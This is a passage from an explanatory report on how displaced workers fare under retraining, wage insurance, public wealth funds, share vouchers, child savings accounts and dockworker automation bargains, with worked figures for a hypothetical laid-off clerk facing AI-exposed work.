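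Caseworkers at job centres decide who gets training, but the records do not identify the caseworkers, so the researchers could not use the Danish method. Instead, they matched each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help, had left the system in the same year, and had come from the same broad occupational group, with similar exposure to AI. They also matched people as closely as they could on age, sex, education, location and other traits.

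The August 2025 version of the study gives these average gains in quarterly earnings, in 2010 dollars, over the nine months after people left the programme. The last column shows each gain as a share of the trainees' earnings before enrolling.

| Trainees | Gain per quarter | Share of earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|
| From more exposed occupations | $1,466 | 13% |
| From less exposed occupations | $1,945 | 20% |
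| Training for more exposed occupations | $1,039 | 9% |
| Training for less exposed occupations | $2,272 | 24% |

If the clerk gained 13 percent of her old $60,000 salary, she would recover about $8,000 of her $15,000 loss. Her prospects would depend heavily on what she trained for. Hyman and colleagues report a 29 percent penalty for aiming at AI-intensive work, which compares a gain of $1,039 with the $1,466 average for everyone who came from an exposed job. That average includes people who trained for another exposed job. People who trained for less exposed work gained $2,272, and the $1,039 gain is 54 percent lower than that. Some of that gap may not come from their choice of course, because the people in the last two rows also started from different jobs and levels of pay.

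The analysis covers only 108,215 periods of training, less than 7 percent of the total, because local boards often leave occupation codes out of the records. It also includes only people who had earnings in all six quarters observed, three before the programme and three after it, so it leaves out anyone who trained and found no job. Hyman and colleagues got nearly identical results when they included such people, which removes much of the concern about this exclusion.

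Two other concerns about the comparison are more serious. Among people from exposed jobs, 30 percent of the trainees were working when they enrolled, compared with 20 percent of the people matched with them, and people who already have a job may do better with or without a course. The trainees also spent nearly two more quarters in the system, and the study doesn't count what they could have earned in that time. If they had lost a full quarter's pay for each extra quarter, each trainee would have lost about $20,800 and would need three and a half years of gains at $1,466 a quarter to make it up. Some worked while they trained, so the true cost is lower, but nine months of follow-up is too short to show whether the gains lasted long enough to cover it.

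The finding that people from exposed jobs gain somewhat less from retraining than others is fairly reliable, but their true gain could be well below the estimated $1,466. If hidden advantages among those who retrained account for $500 of both that estimate and the $1,945 for others, the true gains are $966 and $1,445, and the difference is still $479. Only a bias that affects one group more than the other would change the difference.

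These results do not contradict the Workforce Investment Act trial, which could easily have missed gains of this size because access to vouchers led so few extra people to train.

Hyman and colleagues also built an "AI Retrainability Index", which ranks occupations by how far trainees leaving them move into more AI-exposed work and earn more than matched comparison workers. By this standard, they classify 25 to 40 percent of occupations as AI-retrainable. Legal workers rank first of 23 broad groups, and many of them were paralegals who became insurance claims clerks. But exposure measures what AI could do, so a move from paralegal to claims clerk counts as a success even though software may take over the new job. Office and administrative workers, the group that includes claims clerks, rank 22nd. Customer service representatives in that group mostly ended up in physical jobs such as truck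 driving and moving.

Hyman and colleagues later extended the study to 2024 and 1.9 million periods of training. In the revision, trainees from exposed occupations gained about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 a quarter from 2022 to 2024. The abstract they posted with the National Bureau of Economic Research gives rounder figures, $1,000 and $3,000. Neither abstract mentions the rule that people must have earnings in all six quarters. They attribute most of the increase to moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses that teach skills AI complements. That fits the earlier version, in which people who trained for less exposed work gained most.

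The later figure would be worth $11,600 a year, about twice what trainees gained in a randomised trial of Per Scholas, one of the best sectoral programmes. Ordinary job-centre courses seem unlikely to have improved that much within a few years. Hyman and colleagues point to the state of the labour market as an explanation.

### Whether training works better when jobs are plentiful

In the years after the pandemic, US employers had more vacancies than they could fill. Hyman and colleagues suggest that firms then considered applicants they would normally have ignored, and that a certificate helped them decide whom to hire. On this account, training helps workers most when labour is scarce.

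Card, Kluve and Weber's 2018 review of more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes found suggestive evidence that such programmes do more good when unemployment is high. Employers with many applicants can be choosy, so a course may help a job seeker stand out. Trainees also give up less by attending during a slump, because they are less likely to have found work otherwise.

Part of the disagreement may come from when each study measures the labour market. Someone who starts a two-year course in a slump and finishes in a recovery misses few job offers while studying and then looks for work when firms are hiring. Someone who enrols in a boom and finishes in a slump misses more offers and then looks for work when few firms are hiring, which is roughly what happened to the trade-displaced workers in the 2012 evaluation. Hyman and colleagues group trainees by the year they left the programme,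 so their study mainly measures conditions at the end of training. The review also covers many countries and several kinds of programme, including job-search help and subsidised jobs, while the study by Hyman and colleagues covers only training in the US.

The question matters more for AI than for an ordinary recession. After most recessions, many employers hire again. If AI eliminated office jobs quickly, those jobs might not come back, and many of the displaced workers would move into other trades at once. The large gains of 2022 to 2024 came under the opposite conditions, so they are a poor guide to how well retraining would work then. Where jobs are scarce, a trainee may also gain partly at another job seeker's expense, as happened in the French trial of job-search help.

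### What job-centre users train for

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined about 23 million completed periods of participation at US job centres under the 2014 act and found that about 5 percent included formal training. Among participants whose jobs before and after participation were on record, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry.

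Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's change on a scale from minus one to one. Half of the score is the change in wages and half is the change in how routine the job is, since computers have mostly taken over routine tasks. The typical participant scored 0.01, almost no change. Trainees did better, and 76 percent of them earned more in real terms afterwards. But only 39 percent moved to work with less routine mental activity, and 29 percent to work with less routine manual activity, so many had found better-paid jobs that computers could do about as easily as their old ones.

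Some of the rise in pay is probably recovery from the Ashenfelter dip. Trainees in 2023 had earned about half as much before the programme as other participants, a gap of about $2,600 a quarter, so many had a lot of room to recover. The analysis also leaves out people with no recorded earnings afterwards, which makes the programme look better than it was. The trainees Hyman and colleagues studied had earned about four times as much before enrolling as the 2023 trainees, partly because the study included only people with steady earnings. Their results are therefore a better guide for someone like the clerk, while the study by Jacobs and Canedy better shows whom the system usually trains.

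Customer service was the most common occupation before training, and truck driving was the most common afterwards, with 16.1 percent of trainees. Another 5.2 percent became registered nurses and 4.8 percent licensed practical nurses. Trainees who moved from call centres to trucks became less exposed to language models but were still exposed to self-driving vehicles. Huang and Manning propose giving drivers shares in the case of self-driving vehicles. Jacobs and Canedy left AI exposure out of their score because AI had barely affected the labour market in the years they studied, and because high exposure can mean that AI makes a worker more productive.

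Apprenticeships, in which an employer pays trainees while they learn, had the best results in the study, but they make up only about 2 percent of training under the act. Apprentices have already persuaded an employer to take them on, so Jacobs and Canedy do not claim that the apprenticeship caused the whole difference. Apprenticeships do avoid one weakness of vouchers, since the job exists before the training starts.

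### Longer courses and what they teach

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, who had earlier measured displaced workers' losses in Pennsylvania, went on to study community colleges, the two-year public colleges where many American adults retrain. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005) matched the earnings of people who had lost jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s to the records of 25 colleges. The earnings gains depended heavily on the subject of the course.

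A year of college courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. A year of technical, mathematics or science courses raised earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while a year of less technical courses raised them by little or nothing. This difference may overstate how much the subject matters, because people who choose mathematics may be more able than those who avoid it, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that.

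A 29 percent gain on $45,000 would raise the clerk's pay by about $13,000 a year, making up nearly all of her loss. She would need about three and a half years to earn back a year's lost pay, not counting fees. With a 13 percent gain, she would need almost eight years. A 30-year-old could expect to come out ahead either way, but a 60-year-old might retire before recovering the cost of the course.

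Evidence from Denmark suggests that even a degree can be worthwhile for people in the middle of their careers. In *Changing Tracks* (2023), Humlum, Munch and Plato studied workers who lost physical ability in accidents at work, many of whom could no longer do their manual jobs. They compared workers whose vocational training qualified them for a bachelor's programme with workers who lacked such training. Injured workers who took a degree moved from disability benefits into full-time work and eventually earned about 25 percent more than before their accidents. The researchers estimate that the state recovered its spending on their education four times over.

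They usually chose degrees that built on what they already knew. An injured builder, for example, might study construction management. He could no longer do the physical work, but employers still wanted his knowledge of building. Automation, by contrast, often leaves workers able to do tasks that nobody will pay for. The clerk could follow the Danish workers' example only if her experience with suppliers and accounts were still useful in a job that software could not do, such as auditing disputed contracts. Denmark also charges no tuition and supports people while they study, so an American would face higher costs for the same degree.

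### Wage insurance

Wage insurance gives people a reason to go back to work sooner by topping up a lower wage, but it teaches no skills. Congress added a pilot version for older workers to Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2002, and a permanent version started in 2009. It paid people aged 50 or over half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if their new job paid no more than $50,000.

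If the clerk were 50 and had lost her job to imports, she would have qualified, and her payments would have reached the $10,000 limit after 16 months.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers just under 50 with workers just over 50. The two groups are much alike, but only the older group could claim the payment, so a jump in employment or earnings at 50 is good evidence of what wage insurance did. This design is more convincing than matching because people cannot choose their age, though its results apply only to workers close to that age.

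Workers eligible for wage insurance returned to work about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary on the New York Fed's research blog, reports that they were also more likely to have a job in the first two years after the layoff. Most of the extra earnings came from the shorter time without work. For someone on $45,000 a year, three extra months of work would bring in about $11,000 of the $18,000. This fits Fallick and colleagues' finding that displaced workers who moved almost directly to another job lost nothing on average. The wage insurance result is stronger evidence that speed matters, because the eligible workers were not simply the ones employers wanted most.

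Per dollar, wage insurance compares well with the training in the same programme. Workers could receive at most $10,000 in wage insurance payments and earned $18,000 more over four years. Hyman's trainees earned $50,000 more over ten years, from help that could cost $50,000. Wage insurance also costs nothing when a worker finds no job or takes one at the old wage. However, training can raise a worker's value to employers for longer, while wage insurance stops after two years whether or not the gap in pay has closed. Equitable Growth recommends pairing compensation with help to adjust, and acting quickly after a layoff.

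Wage insurance pays people to take a lower-paid job, whereas Meade hoped that owning property would let them turn one down. A dividend from a shared fund would give the clerk no reason to hurry back to work, and a large one might lead her to wait longer, but wage insurance cannot help her if nobody offers her a job. Wage insurance would also be slow to help if officials first had to establish that she lost her job to automation, as the trade programme's investigators had to do for imports. According to California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work*, Hyman and Till von Wachter, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, are now studying whether ordinary unemployment insurance, which needs no such ruling, supports people in AI-exposed jobs well enough while they look for work.

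## Funds and share schemes that cover whole populations

A stake for every resident, unlike training vouchers and wage insurance, needs no official to decide who qualifies. Over the past half-century, governments have created such stakes by paying residents from a state fund, spending a fund's income on public services, handing out shares in state firms and opening accounts for children. These schemes were not responses to automation, but they provide the best evidence on how much a broad stake pays, what people do with it and how long governments maintain it.

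| Scheme | Source of the capital | Who holds the claim | Can the holder sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund, since 1976 | Oil, gas and mining royalties | The state, which pays residents a yearly dividend | No |
| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, since 1990 | Oil and gas revenue | The state | No |
| Swedish wage-earner funds, 1984–1991 | Taxes on profits and payrolls | Five public funds | No |
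| Czechoslovak vouchers, from 1992 | State-owned firms | Adults who bought a voucher book | Yes, once they had shares |
| Russian vouchers, 1992–1994 | State-owned firms | Every citizen | Yes, immediately |
| UK Child Trust Fund, for births from 2002 to 2011 | General taxation, plus family savings | The child | Not before 18 |
| Trump Accounts, open since July 2026 | Federal budget, plus families, employers and donors | The child | Not before 18 |

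### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million when North Slope oil development began, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). Voters responded in 1976 with a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The first deposit, in February 1977, was $734,000. By June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026).

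The fund has two accounts. The legislature cannot spend the principal, which holds the royalties, but it can spend the investment earnings in the other account by a simple majority vote. State law caps the yearly draw at 5 percent of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. For fiscal 2027, the state may take $4.0 billion, based on an average of $79.9 billion for 2021 to 2025, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Because of the averaging, a crash in share prices lowers the draw only gradually.

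A separate formula covers the dividend. As Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018) sets out, the income available for distribution is 21 percent of the fund's net income over five years, and the law assigns half of that to residents:

$$\text{dividend per person}=\frac{0.5\times0.21\times\text{five years' net income}}{\text{number of recipients}}$$

The Alaska Permanent Fund's net income over the five years to mid-2025 was $25.0 billion, which gives a dividend pool of about $2.6 billion, or around $4,000 a person. The legislature paid $1,000 a person in 2025. In 2026 it paid nearly 600,000 people $1,000 each plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The $1,000 dividend took about 15 percent of the $4.0 billion draw from the fund, and nearly all the rest was available for public services. Sharing out the whole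 draw would have given each recipient about $6,700.

The clerk's $1,200 would replace 8 percent of her $15,000 loss. *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026) quotes an Anchorage financial adviser who suggests spending a third of it, saving a third and splurging the rest, which is advice for a windfall rather than an income. A family of four gets $4,800, though, which is a lot compared with what ordinary households earn from capital. Keithley, who campaigns for a larger dividend, reports in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026) that the middle fifth of US households averaged about $1,300 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income in 2024, against $10,200 for the top fifth.

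Alaska's dividend first fell below the formula amount in 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it after oil prices collapsed. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature decides the amount each year, regardless of the formula. The dividend has since competed with schools and roads for state money, and its size has depended on politics. In 2022, with oil prices high and an election for governor in November, residents received $3,284 each.

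Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so the dividend is the easiest thing for lawmakers to cut when money is short. Keithley objects that this takes most from middle- and lower-income households. He is right if the loss is measured as a share of income, since a cleaner and a surgeon lose the same amount from a $1,000 cut. Lawmakers have protected the fund itself much better than the dividend. The Juneau Empire's *Permanent Fund earnings were record breaking but annual draws are average* (2021) describes strong resistance in both parties to drawing more than the limit, even after a year of exceptional returns.

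The protection does not cover inflation, which erodes the principal unless the legislature tops it up from earnings. In fiscal 2026 lawmakers skipped that payment, which the fund's managers put at $1.6 billion. In *Understanding the Fund*, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation also warns that the spendable account could run too low to cover both the yearly draw and the top-up. It wants a constitutional amendment to merge that account with the principal and limit the draw. The amendment would protect the capital, but residents would still have to fight for their share of the payout every year.

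### Work and poverty in Alaska

A common worry about a universal dividend is that people will stop working. It is hard to test in Alaska because almost everyone there receives the money. Jones and Marinescu built a comparison out of other states, a technique called the synthetic control method. They searched for a weighted average of states that matched Alaska's employment, ages, schooling and industries from 1977 to 1981, before the first dividend, and ended up with a mixture of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. The estimated effect in each later year is

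$$\hat{\alpha}_t=y_{\text{Alaska},t}-\sum_s w_s\,y_{s,t}$$

where *y* is the employment rate and the weights *w* add up to one. They then averaged the yearly gaps from 1982 to 2014. To judge whether the average could be chance, they ran the same procedure 1,836 times on states and years with no new dividend.

The average gap in employment was 0.1 percentage points, and about 94 percent of the placebo runs produced a larger gap. The share of Alaskans working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, apparently mostly among married women. It is unclear from the data whether people cut back from full-time work or entered work through part-time jobs.

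An employment effect of zero is surprising because lottery winners work somewhat less. Based on the lottery estimates, employment in Alaska should have fallen by 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu think the dividend also created jobs because residents spent it locally, and they calculate from other research that this should add about 1.0 point. That would be the opposite of what happened in towns with many robots, where laid-off workers bought less from local shops. Consistent with this explanation, employment effects were close to zero in businesses that sell to Alaskans and looked negative in those that sell elsewhere, though Jones and Marinescu call this evidence suggestive. Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with one another and found that larger dividends reduced working hours, but a comparison within the state would miss jobs that the spending created for everyone.

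The result is consistent with anything from a fall of 3.0 percentage points in the employment rate to a rise of 3.3. About 64 percent of Alaskan adults had jobs before the dividend, so the method could have missed a loss of one job in twenty. The payments were also modest, at about $3,900 a year for an average family. Alaska's experience is good evidence that a dividend of that size does not cause a mass exit from work, but it is little evidence about the effects of one large enough to live on.

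The dividend's effect on poverty is clearer. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, found that it cut the poverty rate among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28 percent to less than 22 percent, and the share of the state's children in poor families from about 15 percent to 10 percent. These calculations subtract the dividend from family incomes, so they do not count any extra work people might do without it. Berman had earlier estimated that cutting the dividend by $1,000 would put another 12,000 to 15,000 people below the poverty line (Anchorage Daily News, *UAA research shows impact of PFD on poverty rates in Alaska*, 2016).

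The dividend's effect on poverty has weakened. After counting the dividend, the poverty rate among rural Alaska Natives rose from 14 percent in 2000 to about 22 percent by the 2010s, according to a summary by Alaska Common Ground. The dividend had not kept up with prices, and more families had fallen too far below the poverty line for it to lift them above it. Iran had the same problem more severely. Its cash payments began in 2011 at 29 percent of median family income, but inflation quickly eroded their value (Berman 2018). A stake indexed to output or share prices would have held its value better than a fixed sum.

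### Norway's fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) gives the value as about $2.3 trillion, which is some $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. This is more than the $375,000 a person needed to cover the clerk's whole loss at a 4 percent return. No other country in this comparison has nearly as much, and Norway started paying into the fund only in 1996.

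Norway's oil fund gets its money from taxes on oil and gas companies and from the state's own stakes in the fields. A unit of the central bank invests it entirely outside Norway, in small holdings in thousands of companies as well as bonds and property. Under a spending rule Parliament adopted in 2001, governments should on average withdraw no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The Ministry of Finance put that return at 4 percent, then lowered it to 3 percent from the 2018 budget (Ministry of Finance, *Fiscal policy in 2026*). The government's budget proposal for 2027 would withdraw 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 percent of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026).

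That withdrawal is worth about $11,000 per Norwegian, roughly nine times Alaska's latest cheque, but Norway does not distribute it to individuals. The money covers the gap between what the state spends and what it raises in taxes outside the oil industry. It pays for hospitals, pensions, and unemployment benefits that replace about 62 percent of a laid-off worker's former pay for up to two years.

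A state that keeps its fund's income can direct the money to particular people. Norway can pay a laid-off worker far more than an equal share and her employed neighbours nothing. The fund is not solely responsible for this, because Denmark has generous benefits without one. A Norwegian who dislikes how the government spends the money can only vote against it.

The state has also come to depend on the fund. *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026*, from Norway's Ministry of Finance, puts spending of fund money at 12.6 percent of the trend output of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and shipping. According to the IMF, the fund was worth about 490 percent of mainland output in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 its value fell by 670 billion kroner, more than the government plans to withdraw in all of 2027. The investments themselves lost only 0.5 percent, and most of the rest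 of the fall probably came from a stronger krone. If a lasting crash cut the fund's value by a third, the rule would eventually remove about 200 billion kroner a year from the budget. Blöchliger reports for the OECD that this risk has started a debate about adding a limit on the growth of public spending.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Swedish unions tried to broaden ownership through company profits. In the 1950s and 1960s their confederation, LO, bargained for the same pay for the same work at every firm, so workers at the most profitable companies accepted less than their employers could have paid, and the owners kept the difference. In 1975 the LO economist Rudolf Meidner proposed to recover it by having each larger firm issue new shares every year, worth 20 percent of its profits, to union-controlled funds.

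The firm would pay no cash, but its other shareholders would own a shrinking part of it. If a company's yearly profit is a fraction π of its share capital, the funds' holding after *t* years is roughly

$$f_t=1-\frac{1}{(1+0.2\,\pi)^t}$$

At a profit rate of 10 percent, Meidner's proposed funds would own half of a company after about 35 years. At 20 percent, they would reach that point in about 18. Workers would not own shares individually or receive dividends. The funds would use their income to buy more shares and pay for things like training union representatives. Meidner wanted to shift control of industry as much as income.

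Swedish employers fought Meidner's plan for eight years, and in October 1983 tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm. By the time the Social Democratic government passed a law that December, it had given up most of his design. Instead of issuing shares, firms paid a tax on profits above a threshold and a small addition to payroll contributions, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. Each fund could hold at most 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, so the five together could not reach a majority. The funds had to pay the pension system a real return of 3 percent a year. Even the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, thought little of them, and during the parliamentary debate a press photographer caught him writing a rude rhyme about them.

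Contributions to Sweden's wage-earner funds stopped in 1990. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished the funds, which then held about 22 billion kronor, or some 2,600 kronor per Swede. Much of the money went to foundations that finance scientific research. Hardly anyone outside the unions protested, probably because no Swede had ever received a statement showing an individual share in the funds.

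The episode shows how strongly owners resist a scheme that takes control as well as income, but the funds were too small and short-lived for anyone to tell whether union ownership would have helped or harmed Swedish companies. Sweden later spread share ownership with less conflict. Since the late 1990s it has put 2.5 percent of each worker's pensionable pay into an individual investment account, locked until retirement. Those accounts have lasted, but like Australia's they depend on having a wage.

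### Vouchers in Czechoslovakia and Russia

After communism, governments in eastern Europe owned most of industry, and their citizens had almost no savings to buy it with. Several governments gave shares away, which put more productive capital into ordinary people's hands in two or three years than any other scheme described here did in decades.

In Czechoslovakia, an adult could buy a book of vouchers for about a week's average pay and bid its points for shares in nearly 1,500 firms. Few people were interested until private investment funds began advertising. The best known, Harvard Capital and Consulting, had no connection with Harvard University. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, promised to buy people out a year later for ten times the book's price. About 8.5 million people took part, and they gave around 70 percent of their points to funds.

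The funds therefore came to control most of the shares. Banks in which the state still held a large stake ran several of the biggest funds and also lent to the firms whose shares the funds held. There were few rules on how managers had to treat small investors. Some managers sold a fund's assets cheaply to their own companies, a practice so common that Czechs had a name for it, tunnelling. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence.

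Starting in October 1992, Russia gave every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could exchange it for shares in Russian companies, put it in a fund or sell it on the street. Prices in Russia had risen roughly 25-fold in a year and many employers paid wages late, so people sold their vouchers. A voucher sold for between about $4 and $20, which for most people covered at most a few weeks' groceries. At $20 each, all 148 million vouchers were worth about $3 billion.

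Workers did better at first than the public. Most firms chose a scheme that let managers and staff buy 51 percent of the shares on easy terms, and insiders held around two-thirds of the average privatised firm by 1994. Managers then bought out workers who needed cash or feared for their jobs. Resale explains only part of the concentration of Russian wealth, however. The largest fortunes came more from the loans-for-shares deals of 1995 and 1996. Banks lent to the government against shares in oil and metals companies that it had never distributed to citizens, then acquired those shares in auctions that the banks ran themselves.

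Russia and the Czech Republic made different mistakes. Russians could sell at once, when they were poor and nobody knew what the shares would be worth. Czechs mostly kept their holdings, but through fund managers they could not monitor. A ban on early sale would have helped the Russians, but it would not have protected Czechs whose fund managers were taking the assets.

### Accounts for children

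Through the Child Trust Fund, the British government gave each child born from September 2002 a voucher for £250, or £500 in poorer families, to invest in an account that was locked until the child turned 18. A second payment followed at age seven. If parents did not use the voucher within a year, the tax authority opened an account for the child, as it did in more than a quarter of cases.

A new coalition government cut the payments in 2010 and ended them for children born after 2 January 2011, which saved about half a billion pounds a year. The 6 million existing accounts carried on, and the first children reached 18 in September 2020. In 2024 the tax authority counted about 670,000 matured accounts that had not been claimed, worth an average of about £2,200. These accounts had been opened automatically, but nobody had made sure that the owners knew about them.

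A randomised trial in Oklahoma tested whether a savings account opened for a child at birth has any effect before it pays out. SEED for Oklahoma Kids, designed by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, enrolled about 2,700 families from a sample of babies born in the state in 2007. The state opened a college savings account holding $1,000 for a randomly chosen half. These families could also open accounts of their own, and the poorer ones had their deposits matched for a time. About one family in six opened an account and fewer than one in ten put in their own money, though almost no control families did either of these things. Giving families the asset therefore worked far better than encouraging them to save for one.

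At about age four, children in the account group scored slightly better on social and emotional development, mainly in low-income households. Their mothers also reported fewer symptoms of depression and higher hopes for the children's education. The effects were small, as was the sum, and the findings are based on the answers of mothers who knew they had received an account. The children turned 18 only in 2025, so the trial's evidence is much stronger on early childhood than on whether the money helps them finish college.

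The United States began a national version in July 2026 with Trump Accounts, which Congress had created the year before in a large tax law. Any child under 18 can have an account, but only citizens born from 2025 to 2028 get the $1,000 federal deposit. The money goes into low-cost index funds of mainly US companies and stays there until the child turns 18, after which the rules largely follow those for retirement accounts. Families and others can contribute up to $5,000 a year.

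Gardels's *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around* describes the programme under an earlier name, MAGA accounts, and says it would automatically enrol every citizen under eight at a cost of about $30 billion a year. The law is narrower: parents have to sign a child up, and $1,000 for each of about 3.6 million births a year comes to $3.6 billion. Gardels also points out that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of shares, which a deposit of this size will hardly alter.

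If the investments return 5 percent a year after inflation, a child whose family adds nothing will have about $2,400 at 18, and one whose family adds the full $5,000 every year will have about $143,000. The public grant is the same for both, but the tax advantage goes mostly to families who already have savings. Because the account belongs to the child, a parent who loses her job cannot draw on it.

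### Why some stakes lasted

Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil revenue that the state already owned or had a settled right to tax, so their governments did not have to take money from anyone who was used to having it. Sweden's tax on profits created wealthy, organised opponents, and Britain's grants came out of the ordinary budget and were among the first things a government cut in a bad year. Automation produces nothing quite like an oil royalty, so several proposals would have AI companies pay a tax in shares. IPPR's *Our Common Wealth* proposes a British fund that would pay young people a dividend and would likewise convert part of the country's private and corporate wealth into public wealth.

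Alaska's fund holds about $153,000 for each person who receives the dividend. Matching that for 340 million Americans would take $52 trillion, well over a year's US output. At Alaska's current payout, each of them would receive only $1,200 a year.

A new fund is also slow to pay out. Suppose a government raises 1 percent of national income in tax every year. If it hands the money out, people receive all of it from the first year. If it invests the money at 5 percent after inflation while the economy grows at 2 percent, it must wait about 24 years before the fund can pay out 1 percent of national income each year and still keep pace with the economy. After that, the payments continue without the tax. A fund therefore works well for sharing the gains of automation with people who are now children, but poorly for helping a displaced clerk who needs the money this year. A government could shorten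 the wait by buying assets with borrowed money, but taxpayers would then bear the loss if share prices fell.

Limits on sale stopped British teenagers from selling their holdings as Russians sold their vouchers, but they also remove the bargaining power that Meade wanted property to give. Alaska's fund avoids this trade-off. Residents cannot sell their place in the fund, but they receive cash from it every October, and those who spend it all are paid again the next year.

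Who manages the money matters most when there are many owners who know little about investing. The managers of Norway's fund hold small stakes in foreign companies and report to a ministry that publishes their results against a benchmark, so they have little chance to favour a friend or rescue a local employer. Czech fund managers in 1994 could do both. No one has shown that the Swedish funds were run dishonestly, but both unions and employers saw them as a means of controlling companies, which was enough to make them a target.

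Governments have found it easier to withdraw a promise than to take back assets held in individuals' names. Britain stopped paying into new accounts but left the old ones alone. Alaska's legislature has kept the fund intact while paying about a quarter of what the dividend formula would give. Sweden wound up funds in which nobody held a personal claim. This supports individual accounts, but five or six countries are too few to establish a general pattern, and Norway is a large exception. No Norwegian owns any part of the oil fund, and the spending rule is an agreement between parties rather than part of the constitution. The rule has survived a quarter of a century and several changes of government, perhaps because almost every Norwegian uses something the fund pays for.

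## Workers who shared in automation gains at their own firms

A national fund pays a worker who loses her job no more than it pays her neighbours. Some workers have won a larger share by bargaining with the employers who were installing the machines. The fullest example is the US waterfront, where dockworkers' unions let employers mechanise and gave up work rules that employers badly wanted to end, in return for money and job guarantees. The dockworkers owned no shares in the shipping companies.

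### The 1960 bargain on the Pacific coast

In the 1950s men loaded most cargo by hand, piece by piece, and labour made up about half the cost of shipping goods by sea, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Pacific longshoremen, through the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won rules that kept the gangs large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes these rules. Employers customarily assigned eight men to each hatch, and four rested while the other four worked. Sling loads of many goods were limited to 2,100 pounds. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to be set down on the pier and moved to another pallet before loading.

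In 1959 the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, agreed to put $1.5 million into a fund while the two sides worked out what those rules were worth. Under the association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*, reached in October 1960, employers would add $5 million a year for five and a half years, bringing the fund to $29 million. In exchange they could install labour-saving machines, stop the double handling and put as few as four men in a hold. They promised not to speed up individual workers. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's contribution. The contract covered about 17,000 workers in 1962, so the fund came to about $310 per worker per year, or about 6 percent of basic pay for a 35-hour week.

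The two sides set aside at least $11 million to top up pay in any port where the new methods cut longshoremen's average week below 35 hours. The rules used each port's tonnage in 1959 and 1960 as a baseline to exclude hours lost to a fall in trade.

Most of the remaining money went to retirement. A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 at 65, or retire from 62 and draw it at $220 a month. The union and employers could also agree to retire men early, and those men got an extra $100 a month. The $7,920 was about a year and a half's basic pay. For the clerk, that would be $90,000, or six years of her $15,000 loss. Only "fully registered" longshoremen and cargo clerks could get money from the fund, and they needed nine years of full registration to qualify for retirement money.

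Workers hardly needed the pay guarantee. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and $13 million remained in the fund when the agreement ended in 1966, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. The union voted to give $1,200 to each of the coast's 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The next agreement dropped the 35-hour guarantee and raised the retirement sum to $13,000. Workers were partly lucky, because the fund had a fixed size and the first agreement would have cut everyone's benefits in proportion if the money had run short.

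Sharing the gains from containers proved harder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* reports that about 15,000 workers struck for 134 days in total in 1971 and 1972, largely over who would pack containers and how much work employers would guarantee. The settlement promised 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered workers and 18 to partly registered ones, and limited the employers' cost to $5.2 million a year. Employers also agreed to pay $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge ruled this payment illegal within months.

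The Pacific contracts covered about 18,000 workers in 1958 and 13,000 in 1973. Lincoln Fairley, a former research director of the union, wrote in 1979 that membership had declined but "no one has been laid off", and that earnings had risen (quoted in Air Freight News). His account is consistent with the contracts, which let the workforce shrink only as people retired or left.

The partly registered "B men", many of them young and black, had no claim on the 1960 fund. Sunny Lim, who researches San Francisco's longshoremen, writes about 82 B men who lost their jobs in 1963, in Lim's view without just cause, and fought the union and the employers in court for 17 years. Established dockworkers kept their jobs while the losses fell on junior workers and people the ports never hired, unlike among telephone operators, where the women already in the job had lost the most.

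The protection was still in place in 2002, when employers won the right to bring in technology that would eliminate the positions of at least 400 marine clerks. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reports that these clerks would retrain for other dock work and that every unionised dockworker would have a job until retirement. The retraining came with a guaranteed job, which US job centres cannot offer.

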